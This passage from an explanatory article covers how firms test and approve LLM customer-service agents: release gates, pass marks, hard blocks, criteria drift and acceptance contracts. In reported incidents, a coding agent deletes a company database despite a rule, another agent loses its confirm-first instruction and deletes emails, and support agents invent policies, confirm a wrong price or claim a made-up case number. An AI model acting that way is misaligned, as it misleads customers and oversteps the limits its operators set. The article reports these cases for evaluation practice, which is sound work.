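| Task success | Tests completed without a recorded fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
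| Context | Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier messages | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time | The time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety | Attacks and forbidden requests that it handled properly | At least 95% | 96% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers citing a source, among those that need one | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promotes a new version only if all five measures reach their thresholds. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, the verdict is rollback, and the gate rejects the version. In all other cases the verdict is hold, and the engineers decide. The threshold for evidence coverage is 80%, so a score below 56% means a rollback, and a score from 56% up to 80% means a hold.

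The 70% line suits some measures better than others. For safety it works out at 66.5%, so the gate would hold, rather than roll back, a version that failed three safety tests in ten. The published pseudocode also doesn't allow for measures where lower is better, such as response time. Taken literally, it would roll back a version that answers in eight seconds and promote one that takes a minute. Lumytics's own gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted fast versions, but a firm that copies the pseudocode would need to correct it first.

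Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 of 38 runs, rolled back two and held none. The largest test bank, with 133 tests, took about 13 minutes to run, so testing after every change was practical.

Both rollbacks came in the first two runs. In each, the assistant completed every task but gave no source for half of the answers that needed one, so task success was 100% and evidence coverage was 50%. That gap is a good argument for giving each measure its own mark. By the third run, coverage had risen to 100%.

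After that, the gate never blocked a version, and most of its measures never came close to doing so. Task success stayed at least 11.5 points above its threshold, and context stayed at 100%. Versions run on the same tests always got the same safety score, which was 97% on 59 or 86 tests, 98% on 88 and 96% on 106. Response time came closest to blocking a release, at 14.6 seconds against a limit of 15.

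The assistant had no outside users in those four weeks, so there were no customer complaints to compare with the verdicts, though all 36 promoted versions may have been good. Maiorano reports that no promoted version led to a rollback in a later run, but this shows only that the gate's verdicts were consistent with each other. He also recalculated the verdicts with some measures left out. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted the two versions it rolled back, while leaving out safety would have changed no verdicts. The recalculation assumes those two versions were the severe failures, so it can't independently confirm that they were. No run ended in a hold, so the study provides no evidence about how well that verdict works.

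### Sixty answers that people checked

Maiorano compared the gate with human opinion on 60 test cases, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people and an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) assessed the cases without seeing the verdicts. The judge could accept an answer only if the answer dealt with the request, invented nothing and stayed within safe limits. The two people's counts below are calculated from the published agreement rates and kappas.

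| Who assessed the answers | Rejected, of the 20 that the system failed | Rejected, of the 40 that it passed | Agreement with the system | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 | 63.3% | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 | 63.3% | 0.13 |

Neither the two people nor the judge agreed with the system much more often than chance would produce. The second person rejected 10% of the answers in both groups, so the system's verdict did not predict that person's opinion. The two people agreed with each other on 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.36). The judge agreed with the first person on 80.0% (kappa 0.44) and with the second on 73.3% (kappa 0.15).

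According to Maiorano, this is because the automatic checks and the readers assess different things. Of the 20 failed cases, 16 took too long, and the other four followed a wrong path through the agents or had a fault in extracting the measurements. These problems don't show in the text of an answer, and the judge accepted nine of the 16 slow answers and all four of the others.

This explains the disagreement over the failed cases but not over the passed ones. The judge rejected nine answers that the automatic checks had passed. Some broke off, invented product features, gave stock responses to specific questions or were in the wrong language, all faults that customers would notice.

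The gate's average task success was 97.9%. If the sampled cases were typical, success would have been roughly 90% by the second person's standard, 85% by the first person's and 77% by the judge's. Only the last is below the 80% mark. The judge may have been too strict, and with only 40 passed cases, the share it would reject could plausibly be from 12% to 38%. Even so, a firm should have people read some of the passed answers before it treats an 18-point margin as comfortable.

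### Whether the tests became too familiar

During the study the test bank grew from 59 questions to 133, with new ones drawn from staff use of the assistant, earlier failures and deliberate attacks. Task success fell slightly as the bank grew, a trend that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Maiorano cites this as evidence against overfitting, which he describes as writing tests to match answers the system already gives well. If the team had been writing easy questions, he argues, success should have stayed level or risen.

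That is reasonable evidence that the new questions weren't chosen to flatter the assistant. But the team may still have tuned the assistant to questions it already knew, and the results for each size of bank are consistent with this:

| Questions in the bank | Task success in the first run | Task success in the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 100% | 100% |
| 86 | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 88 | 95.5% | 100% |
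| 106 | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 133 | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Each time the team added questions, success dropped and then recovered. Both real improvements and fixes that only work for the questions in the bank would produce this pattern. The overall decline doesn't help distinguish the two, because harder questions can lower the score even while the team is overfitting. Maiorano says it would take experiments with a fixed set of questions to tell whether the tests got harder or the system got worse.

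The assistant's first score on new questions would be more informative. Just before the bank grew to 106 questions, the assistant had passed all 88 in the old one. In the first run with the larger bank, it failed seven. If the bank kept its old questions and all seven failures were among the 18 new ones, the assistant passed only 11 of those 18, or 61%. Its actual score on the new questions may have been higher, since the assistant sometimes failed old questions too.

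An integrator can track this figure at no extra cost by separately recording the agent's first result on each new scenario, before anyone fixes the failures. A large gap between these first results and the overall score suggests that the agent has been tuned to the test suite.

### How an average hides a fatal defect

Lumytics required every measure to pass. A single overall score is easier to put in a report, but it can hide a serious problem. Suppose the refund agent gets these results:

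| What the tests measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pays the right amount | 97% |
| Explains its decision clearly | 96% |
| Replies on time | 99% |
| Stays polite | 98% |
| Refuses to pay out someone else's refund | 50% |

The average is 88%, so the agent goes live if the pass mark is 85%. If 20 people a month then try to collect someone else's refund, about ten of them succeed. Similarly, the four percentage scores from Lumytics's first run average 87%, even though half of the answers that needed a source had none.

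Weighting the measures by importance helps less than one might expect. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a tool that calculates

overall score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of the weights

for up to six measures. A firm can choose weights that put cost, risk or response time first. Policy compliance counts for 25% of the score when risk comes first and 15% when response time does. An agent that broke policy every time but was perfect otherwise would therefore score 75% or 85%.

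For this reason, the tool also fails any version that breaks policy, whatever its overall score. Maiorano tested this by removing important safety rules from the prompt of a system that sorts customer support tickets. On 60 tickets, the share sorted correctly rose from 28% to 35% and replies came slightly faster, but policy compliance fell from 97% to zero, and the tool rejected the new prompt.

Another weakness of the formula is that it leaves out any measure without a result. With the risk-first weights, an agent that scores 50% on policy and 95% on everything else gets about 84% overall. If the firm forgets to run the policy tests, the score rises to 95%. The tool lists missing measures next to the score, but a firm in a hurry may look only at the score. It is safer to stop the release until the result is available, as Protom does with its "not evaluable" verdict.

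### Hard blocks and readiness bands

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines an average with hard blocks in the ProofAgent Index, which belongs to a testing tool from his company, ProofAgent.ai. The index uses four scores out of 100. They cover the agent's behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions, documents and tool descriptions (Q), evidence of compliance with the relevant rules (C), and governance (G), meaning who owns, approves and monitors the agent. With equal weights,

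index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

This is a geometric mean, so a single low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The difference can be small, though. The geometric mean of the refund agent's five scores is 85.3%, which is still just above the pass mark.

Hard blocks deal with the defects that an average can hide. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, misuse of a tool and missing compliance evidence. Any one of them caps the index at 64, one point below the minimum for release. The result then falls into one of four bands:

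- Blocked, if a hard block applies.
- Not ready, if the index is below 65.
- Ready with caveats, from 65 up to 85.
- Ready, at 85 or above.

The tool's report also gives the score before the cap, so readers can see whether a blocked agent is improving even when its capped score stays at 64.

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 setups, one for each combination of field (healthcare or finance), model (one of three), and instructions and controls (poor or good). He calculated each setup's index from 25 turns designed to trip up the agent, then gave the agent a separate ten-turn exam. Eight of the 12 setups failed the exam.

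The published scores don't show that the hard blocks helped. Blocks applied to six setups, but all six already scored below 57, so the cap changed nothing. Bousetouane nevertheless reports that the cap raised AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing setup has a lower index than a passing one, from 0.97 to 0.98. Identical scores must give the same AUC, so at least one of these figures can't come from the published scores.

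The behaviour score also predicted exam results better than the paper reports. Every setup that passed the exam scored at least 96 for behaviour, and every setup that failed scored about 52 or less, which gives an AUC of 1 rather than the paper's 0.80. On these figures, the other three scores added nothing to the prediction, although a firm may need them for legal or practical reasons.

The "ready with caveats" band did worst. Two of its three setups failed the exam. One had scored only 52 for behaviour, but scores of 92 and 93 for the rest raised its index to 80. Good documents and a named owner had offset the agent's frequent misbehaviour. A firm would do better to set a minimum score for behaviour in tests and check the paperwork separately.

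For the refund agent, the main ways of combining scores compare as follows:

| Rule | Verdict on the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure must reach 80% | Stop | The more measures there are, the more often chance stops a good agent |
| Ordinary average of at least 85% | Release | Good scores hide a fatal one |
| Geometric mean of at least 85% | Release | The same, to a lesser degree |
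| Average with hard blocks | Stop | One grading error can stop a release |

Requiring an agent to pass every measure can reject many good agents. If a good agent has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent measures, it passes all five only 77% of the time. Hard blocks are even more sensitive to mistakes. If a grader wrongly reports a fatal defect in 1% of good conversations, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 conversations. The release should therefore wait until a person has read every conversation that triggered a block.

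A small firm is probably best served by a few hard blocks on actions it could never accept, such as paying a stranger, and separate scores for everything else. The report can still include an overall score, but that score shouldn't decide the release.

When only a few tests cover a hard block, some risk remains even if the agent passes them all, so the firm may want to limit what the agent can do at first.

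### Between yes and no

After a hold, a "ready with caveats" or Bhardwaj's "inconclusive", the integrator and the shop still have to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. They have four main options, which they can combine.

In **shadow running**, the agent receives real customer messages and drafts replies and tool calls, but the software doesn't send the replies or run the calls. Staff answer the customer as usual and later compare the drafts with what they did. No customer is exposed to the agent's mistakes, and at 1,000 conversations a month the shop can collect 200 in about six days. But because customers respond to the staff member and not to the agent, the shop learns only whether each next step was right, not how the agent would have handled a whole conversation.

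The shop can give the agent a small share of traffic, say 5% of conversations, to handle from start to finish. This tests complete conversations with real customers, but it is slow. If the agent gets 50 conversations a month, collecting 200 takes four months. The shop should choose the conversations at random, because if staff pass on only the simple ones, the agent will look better than it is.

Under a refund cap, the agent works with all customers but can pay only small refunds, and the shop raises the cap in steps. The cap does not prevent the agent from wrongly refusing refunds.

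Huo and colleagues advise firms to sort an agent's decisions into those a person must approve first, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent can make alone. At the shop, staff might approve all refusals and any refund above €50, review a sample of smaller refunds the next day, and let the agent send return labels by itself.

A trial needs written conditions for ending, or it can easily become permanent without anyone deciding it should. For example, the firms could agree to move the agent from shadow running to 5% of traffic if at least 189 of 200 drafts are right, a clear pass at a 90% mark, and no draft would have paid the wrong person. A single payment to the wrong person during the live trial would return the agent to shadow running.

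The limits also have to be built into the software, because a model can ignore or lose an instruction. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports that this happened to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026. She had tried an OpenClaw agent on a dummy inbox and told it to confirm before acting. On her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent lost the instruction and started deleting her emails. A small trial can therefore miss faults that appear only at full scale.

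Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports a similar failure at the software company PocketOS. A coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, despite a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission. The company recovered its data two days later.

### What reopens the gate

A change in the underlying model is the most important reason to repeat the tests, even if the developer describes the new model as better. Maiorano gave three OpenAI models the same prompts and documents and measured faithfulness, which is how far the documents support the answer. On one set of finance questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 78% and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 39%. GPT-5.2 was also slower, with 95% of its replies arriving within about nine seconds, compared with four for GPT-4.1 mini.

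These models are now old, and their scores were much closer on scientific claims. Maiorano suspects that GPT-5.2 paraphrased more freely, which the automatic measure penalises, and that the prompt didn't suit it. No person checked the answers, so some of the drop in score may not reflect worse answers. Still, a firm that swapped the models without testing would have had no warning of the difference.

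Other changes call for new tests too:

| What changes | What the firm should repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | The whole suite, the hard-block tests and a check of the LLM judge against fresh human labels |
| The prompt | The whole suite, since even a small edit can remove a rule that matters |
| A new tool or a higher refund cap | Tests of the limit itself and attempts to misuse the tool |
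| The shop's policy, prices or products | The affected scenarios, after someone has corrected their expected answers |
| An incident or a new kind of complaint | A new scenario based on the case, then the whole suite |

The gate in Maiorano's tool compares each new version with the previous one. This catches sudden drops but can miss a slow decline. If the gate allows a one-point drop each time, the score can fall ten points over ten releases without any of them failing. The firm therefore also needs a fixed pass mark.

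A model change is also the hardest to control, because the developer decides when it happens. If the developer offers fixed versions, the integrator should use one, note its retirement date and start testing the replacement well before then. If the integrator uses a name that always refers to the latest model, the agent can change suddenly.

Running the same 20 scenarios every week is a cheap way to detect a drop in an agent's pass rate. Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of them and the firm investigates whenever four or more fail. If the runs are independent and the scenarios equally hard, false alarms will occur in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the true pass rate drops to 80%, the firm has a 59% chance of noticing in the first week and 83% within two.

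Some faults leave no time for a retest. Zendesk (2026), whose platform runs AI agents for customer service, reported that problems at OpenAI caused slow responses and errors for some Zendesk customers for 52 minutes on June 19. Such problems can make an agent worse even if neither the platform nor the firm using it has released a change. The shop needs a fallback for these cases, such as sending customers straight to staff.

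### A support agent that invented a rule

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that customers who contacted support got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. eWeek quotes Sam's claim that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription". Michael Truell, a co-founder, acknowledged the mistake and wrote that the company was investigating a bug, according to the Deccan Herald. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that the episode reportedly led customers to cancel their subscriptions.

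Many of the conditions discussed so far would have missed this. The reply could have been fast, polite and on topic. A cap on refunds or human approval of payments would not have prevented the harm, which came from what the reply said. Comparing databases would have caught it only if the correct end state included something Sam failed to do, such as passing the case to staff.

Evidence coverage comes closest to catching an invented policy. If the agent has to cite a company document for every statement about company policy, it will have no real document to cite for one it made up. But Lumytics's version checks for signs of a citation, not whether the source supports the claim, so a made-up reference could pass. Its 80% threshold also allows one answer in five to have no source. For a support agent, it is better to treat an invented policy as a hard block, and to check that the cited document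 exists and supports what the agent wrote.

Even a hard block works only if the test suite contains a scenario that triggers it. Nobody could have written a test for this bug before it appeared, but Cursor could have tested the agent with a customer whose problem no document explains, where the right answer is to admit not knowing and pass the case to a person. After release, a sudden rise in questions about logouts could have alerted staff to take over those conversations.

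A more recent case shows why a citation isn't always enough. Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer in 2026 that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error for 48. The customer questioned the increase, and the company's AI agent confirmed it (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the agent also apologised for "unclear messaging" while repeating the wrong figure. The company shut the agent down. The agent could have cited a genuine company email to support its answer, but a check against the current price list would have caught the error, provided the list was correct.

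Mitchell also describes a Facebook support agent that told a customer it had escalated his case and gave him a made-up case number. The agent had created no ticket, so a database comparison would have caught the false claim.

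## Who writes the pass criteria

In the invented example, the six-person firm set its own pass mark of 90%. The refund agent passed 92 times out of 100, so it meets that mark but would miss one of 95%. Whoever sets the mark therefore has a large influence on the release decision, as does whoever decides whether asking for the order number three times counts as a failure.

### The possible authors

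The process owner in this table is the person at the client who is responsible for the work the agent takes over. At the shop, that is the head of returns.

| Possible author | Knows best | Would like | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer who built the agent | The prompt, the tools and how the agent has failed before | Tests that run quickly and a mark the agent can reach | Costs that appear only in the shop's accounts |
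| The integrator's manager | The contract, the budget and the deadline | Delivery on time and a satisfied client | Rare cases that take days to build |
| The client's process owner | The policy, the complaints and what mistakes cost | Fewer losses and less work for staff | Ways of failing that no employee would think of |
| Experts, such as experienced returns staff | Exceptions that nobody has written down | Decisions that are right by the standards of the trade | What the tests cost to build and run |
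| The platform provider, through default metrics | What thousands of agents have in common | Measures that suit every customer from the first day | This shop's rules |
| A language model that drafts tests | Whatever text someone gives it | Nothing, as far as the release is concerned | Whatever that text leaves out |

Customers aren't in the table because firms seldom ask them for criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that included people like them. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models wrote criteria for judging AI answers, first after seeing only the request and then after reading three answers.

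The experts wrote specific, factual criteria. For a question about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted only cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. The lay users cared more about plain language and layout, and the models' criteria mostly restated the request. The clearest gap was in criteria about questions the AI should ask the client. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 of these, while the lay users and the models wrote none. The models still had none after reading the answers.

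The sample is small. The models also date from 2024, and the researchers deliberately gave them minimal instructions, so a current model with better instructions would probably do better. But the experts' advantage came from knowing things that weren't in the request, and a returns clerk has the same advantage over anyone who has only read the policy.

amBrain's *How to Test an AI Assistant Before Launch*, a guide from an integrator in Armenia, gives the client most of the work. The client's experts write the expected answers, a second expert checks each one, and the process owner signs off. If two careful people disagree about an answer, the policy behind it is probably unclear, and the client should fix the policy as well as the test. This is one firm's advice and not a research finding, but it puts each decision with someone who has the knowledge to make it.

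A process owner working alone can still write a bad criterion. Sinha, Yildirim and Singh (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Series*, a Microsoft talk, give "95% inquiries resolved without escalation" as an example of a goal. As a pass criterion, it would count every handover to staff as a failure, even when the agent was right to ask for help. The programmer would probably notice this, because it is easy to build an agent that never hands over.

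Default metrics take the least effort. Microsoft suggests starting with "default data and default grading" and adding specialised tests as the agent matures. Hamming, a firm that tests voice agents, advertises more than 50 quality metrics on its *Voice Agent Integrations* page. General measures such as relevance and clarity can catch a broken agent, but the refund agent could score well on them while counting the returns period from the wrong date.

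### Tests drafted from the agent's own prompt

Several platforms can also write the test cases. Hamming generates scenarios from the agent's prompt. Salesforce (2025) describes a tool that extracts questions and answers from the documents an agent uses, such as a hotel's FAQ on check-in times and pets. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, can generate a quick test set of ten questions from the agent's description, instructions and capabilities.

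Tests drafted from the agent's prompt have the same omissions as the prompt. Suppose the refund agent's prompt says "no refunds after 30 days" and doesn't mention that different time limits apply to faulty goods. A customer writes on day 40 about a kettle that has never worked properly, and the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If a model drafts the test from the same prompt, the expected answer will also be a refusal, and the agent will pass. Adding more tests from that prompt or raising the pass mark won't reveal the problem.

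Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* warns that questions generated from an agent's own knowledge are useful for testing how the agent uses that knowledge but not for finding gaps in it.

A similar fault can occur in the code that grades the agent. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write such code, describes a checker written by the model Qwen3.7 Plus. The checker required a value that the agent was allowed to leave out because the software would fill in a default. It passed the tests that the model had written for it, because every successful example of that step included the value. In a hidden evaluation, it rejected four of nine correct cases.

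Drafting criteria from the agent's replies risks building the replies' mistakes into the criteria. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, models that had read the answers tended to turn what was already there into criteria. When an AI answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both, but the models didn't flag the problem.

Criteria drafted by a model are a useful start. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners tried a tool that suggests criteria for grading a model's output. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. They then deleted some and added one or two of their own.

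The same paper reports a small experiment on what human choice adds. The researchers graded 100 product descriptions and found 49 of them bad. A fully automatic tool produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad ones. With a second tool, the researchers chose the criteria, and four checks caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. Human choice may not explain all of the improvement, because the two tools also selected their checks differently and the people choosing the criteria were on the team that had graded the descriptions.

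The integrator can avoid much of the problem by giving the model material that the prompt's author didn't use, such as old complaints, refund records and the consumer rules for faulty goods. Once the agent has users, Copilot Studio can also build test sets from their questions. Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio* recommends asking experts for "undocumented nuances" and having the agent's builder review every draft. The review works better if the head of returns does it too, because the builder may be the person who left the information out of the prompt.

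### A mark set from the agent's own scores

Once the criteria exist, someone has to choose the pass mark. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* gives an unusually open account of how Lumytics did this. Before the study began, the company's assistant was completing about 92–95% of tasks. Maiorano set the pass mark 12 to 15 points lower, at 80%, so that the team could keep adding features while the gate blocked versions with systemic faults.

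A mark like this detects large drops in quality, but a version that failed 20% of its tasks would still pass, even though that is two and a half to four times the failure rate the team started with. The calculation doesn't include the consequences of a failed task for the user. If the assistant had initially completed 70% of its tasks, the same method would have produced a mark of about 55%.

Two of Lumytics's other marks relate more to users. The 15-second limit on response time came from internal trials where people consistently gave up on slower replies. For evidence coverage, Maiorano reasoned that users expect a source for at least four in five claims that need one, and also set the mark below the 88–95% the assistant was already reaching.

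### A mark worked out from harm

The shop can instead begin with what mistakes cost. For each kind of mistake,

tolerable mistakes per month = money the shop will accept losing to them ÷ cost of one

pass mark = 1 − tolerable mistakes ÷ chances per month to make that mistake

Suppose 300 of the shop's 1,000 monthly conversations are refund requests it should grant, 100 are refund requests it should refuse, and 600 are about something else. The shop has graded a sample of old chats to estimate how often its staff make mistakes. All the figures here are invented.

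| Mistake | Cost of one | Staff now | An agent that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that isn't due | €40 | 5 in 100 (€200) | 10 in 100 (€400) |
| Refuses a refund that is due | €60 | 3 in 300 (€180) | 30 in 300 (€1,800) |
| Gives a wrong or useless answer to another question | €5 | 24 in 600 (€120) | 60 in 600 (€300) |
| Total per month | | €500 | €2,500 |

The 90% agent loses the shop money if it saves €1,500 a month in staff time after running costs, because its extra mistakes cost €2,000.

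The shop might decide to spend €300 of the saving on extra mistakes, which gives it a budget of €800. It could allow no more wrong refusals than staff make now, since these harm customers and may break consumer law. That uses €180. The rest covers eight wrong payments (€320) and 60 useless answers (€300). The pass marks are then:

- 92% for requests the agent should refuse
- 99% for requests it should grant
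- 90% for everything else

These pass marks allow 71 bad conversations a month instead of 100, at less than a third of the cost. The original 90% mark is acceptable for routine questions but far too low for valid refund requests. Paying a stranger is still a hard block, so it has no pass mark.

Separate marks also match what practitioners ask for. amBrain advises judging wrong facts more strictly than missing answers. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to tolerate failures on some criteria while others "must absolutely pass".

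Showing that the agent meets the 99% mark would take about 300 valid requests without a wrong refusal, so having staff approve every refusal may be less work. Reviewing about 100 refusals a month at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. The pass mark for valid requests can then be much lower, because staff will correct most wrong refusals before the customer sees them.

The €60 is the least reliable figure because it is mostly a guess about how much a disappointed customer would have spent in future. If the true cost is €30, the 90% agent's extra mistakes cost €1,190 a month and the shop comes out slightly ahead. The shop should therefore try several values. It should also count the customer's loss. Wrongly refusing a refund saves the shop the amount of the refund, so a calculation that includes only the shop's money could favour an agent that refuses too often.

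Comparing the agent with staff also has a limit. An agent may make the same mistake with every customer who returns a gift, whereas mistakes vary from one employee to another. Even if the agent makes only as many mistakes as the staff do, the result can be much worse for those customers.

### What clients leave out

A calculation like this requires the shop to know what counts as a mistake, and clients often describe the work too loosely for that. Lu and colleagues turned the loose requirements of seven companies into 94 tests, using four stages:

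1. They looked for partners with real tasks, experts who could help write the criteria, and data they were willing to share in anonymous form.
2. They drew out the requirements over about a month with each company, in visits and at least weekly meetings. The company demonstrated its work, the two sides agreed which part to test, and experts supplied or checked the right answers.
3. They put each task into a standard package with a description, settings, input files, a grading program and, where possible, a reference answer.
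4. They ran strong agents on the tasks, compared the grades with the partner's own judgement and revised the tests, usually three or four times.

The second stage revealed the most about what an agent had to do. One company that manages clinical trial data asked for an agent to convert Word documents into JSON, a format that software can read. The meetings showed that the agent would also have to work out the phases of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields on a form and check the result against the trial's constraints. An agent could have passed a test based on the original request by producing a correctly formatted file with the wrong visit dates.

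Practitioners also left out requirements that seemed obvious to them. The shop might do the same when it writes "handle returns according to our policy". Perhaps staff always give regular customers a few extra days, or take back Christmas presents until the end of January, and nobody mentions it because everyone who works there knows.

Clients can also easily forget to specify what the agent should do when a task is impossible. In Lu and colleagues' purchasing tests, most agents that faced conflicting constraints invented a "best effort" solution instead of reporting the conflict. Without a written requirement to report impossible tasks, a client has no criterion that catches this failure.

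The researchers preferred to take answers from real business decisions when available, such as which candidates a company had invited to interview. The shop could use its refund records the same way, but past decisions include past mistakes. If staff have been wrongly refusing gift returns for years, an agent will pass a test based on those records by doing the same. Someone should check the answers against the policy and the law first.

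Lu and colleagues don't compare their method with a less time-consuming one, and a month of meetings would be too much for a returns agent. A smaller version might take two afternoons. The integrator watches a returns clerk handle 20 real cases, asks the reason for each decision and writes down every reason that isn't in the policy. It then shows the clerk 20 of the agent's conversations and asks which ones are wrong.

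### When grading changes the criteria

That second afternoon is likely to produce new criteria, because people change their standards as they grade. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. In their study, nine practitioners graded how well a model picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Their standards changed in two ways, each seen in five of the nine.

Some participants added criteria after seeing an unexpected type of bad output. One said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Adding criteria makes the test more complete, while loosening the proper-noun rule lowers the standard to fit what the model does.

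People can also interpret the same written criterion differently. All the participants wanted to exclude hashtags, but one wanted "#Nike" ignored altogether, while another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which matched only the second interpretation.

In later work, Szymanski and colleagues also saw people add and refine criteria after reading answers. Experts, lay users and models began to agree with each other, often on features the answers already had. The researchers warn that this can amount to fitting the criteria to the output. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, treats drift in criteria as an established problem for tools that require them upfront. It adds that finding criteria in individual outputs isn't enough for scoring, because the rules must also separate good from mediocre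 work and cover every case. Several of Lu and colleagues' partners raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

amBrain advises the parties to agree on pass marks before the first run. Rasa's *AI agent release criteria*, a guide from a company that makes software for building agents, similarly tells the domain owner to set the criteria before examining the results. The reason is that a team that has just missed its mark by two conversations will be tempted to decide that two of the failures were acceptable.

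Firms can revise their criteria and still test against fixed ones if they use separate conversations for each stage. They first grade perhaps 30 trial conversations, argue about them and change the criteria as often as they like. Then they stop changing the criteria and run the release test on scenarios they held back. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, so 30 is plausible for a simple agent, though nobody has established the right number.

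New problems will still turn up in the release test. For these, the firms can keep dated versions of the criteria with reasons:

| Version | Change | Reason | Passes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 March | First criteria | Returns policy and old chats | – |
| 2, 9 March | Asking for the order number more than twice is a failure | Found in the trial conversations | 26, then 24 of 30 |
| 3, 20 March | Store credit is acceptable if the customer agrees to it | The release test failed four such conversations | 92, then 96 of 100 |

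The third change would turn an inconclusive result into a clear pass without any improvement in the agent, though the change itself may be sensible. Rasa treats moving a threshold after a failure as a new product decision that should be recorded. Under a stricter rule, a change that makes the test harder would take effect at once, and a change that makes it easier would take effect only with a fresh set of scenarios. The shop, not the integrator, should approve the easier version. After either kind of change, someone has to regrade the earlier conversations, or the scores of two versions of the agent won't be comparable.

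### Acceptance tests in the contract

Pass criteria have little force if nothing happens when the agent misses them. Microsoft's advice on this is mixed. Its Copilot Studio guide tells builders to treat evaluations as supportive signals, not rigid gates, while Sinha and colleagues say of test results that "if it doesn't block, it doesn't count". When an integrator builds an agent for a client, their contract can specify what happens if the agent misses the criteria.

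Contracts for custom software often give the client a fixed period to test what the supplier delivers. If the software passes, the client accepts it in writing and a payment falls due. If it fails, the supplier corrects the faults and submits it again, and after repeated failures the client may be able to reject it. Some contracts also treat silence, or use of the software in the business, as acceptance.

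An agent needs more precise terms, because its results vary from run to run. For the refund agent, the two firms could agree on the following:

| Question | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Who supplies the cases? | The shop writes them from its own tickets and keeps them from the integrator until the test. The integrator may object to a case that contradicts the written policy. |
| Who grades them? | Code checks the payments. Someone from each firm reads the failures, and the policy decides disputes. |
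| How many runs count? | All of them. Nobody may discard a run because of its score. |
| Who signs? | The head of returns, after the integrator has confirmed which version the test covered. |
| What happens after a failure? | The integrator has two weeks to fix the agent at its own cost, and the next test uses new cases. |
| What happens after a second failure? | The shop may leave and get its money back, or take a narrower agent at a lower price. |
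| What happens when the model changes? | The acceptance lapses and the firms repeat the test. The contract states who pays. |

The required score also determines who bears the risk of a misleading test result. If the contract requires 96 passes in 100, enough to be confident that the true pass rate is above 90%, many good agents will fail by chance. An integrator that understands this will refuse the term or charge more. If the contract requires only 90, some weak agents will pass. A fair compromise is to treat a score between the two as inconclusive, run another 100 new cases and count all 200 together. The agent would then need 189 passes in total, and one with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 70% chance of getting them.

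The shop should be particularly careful with contract terms that treat silence or use as acceptance. Under such a term, a month's trial with real customers might count as approval of an agent that nobody at the shop has tested. The contract can state that a limited trial isn't acceptance.

amBrain advises the client to keep the test set. With it, the client can give the same cases to another integrator after the contract ends, or check a new version itself. The cases may contain customers' personal data, so they need the same protection as the tickets they came from.

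A shop considering a subscription to a ready-made agent may not be able to negotiate any of this. It can still write 50 test cases, run them during a free trial and decline to subscribe if the results are poor.

### The release record

Whatever the contract requires, someone should be able to find out a year later why the agent went live. Rasa's template asks for the versions of the agent and the tests, the intended users, the agreed criteria, raw counts, failed examples, exclusions, the decision, and the person who can pause the release. Sinha and colleagues add the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk and the changes that will trigger a new evaluation. All of this fits on one page:

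| Entry | The refund agent, 20 March |
|---|---|
| What goes live | Agent 1.4, with the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| For whom | Customers of the online shop who write in English |
| Criteria | Version 2, which the head of returns approved on 9 March, before the test |
| Results | 92 of 100 passed, in one run. No payment to a wrong person in 60 separate attempts |
| Failures | Four offers of store credit, two wrong refusals, two useless answers, with links to all eight conversations |
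| Not tested | Gift returns and customers who write in a second language |
| Decision | Limited release. Refunds up to €50, and staff approve every refusal |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of returns, by name |
| Who can stop the agent, and when | Anyone on the support desk, after one payment to a wrong person or three overturned refusals in a week |
| What reopens the decision | A new model, prompt, tool or returns policy |
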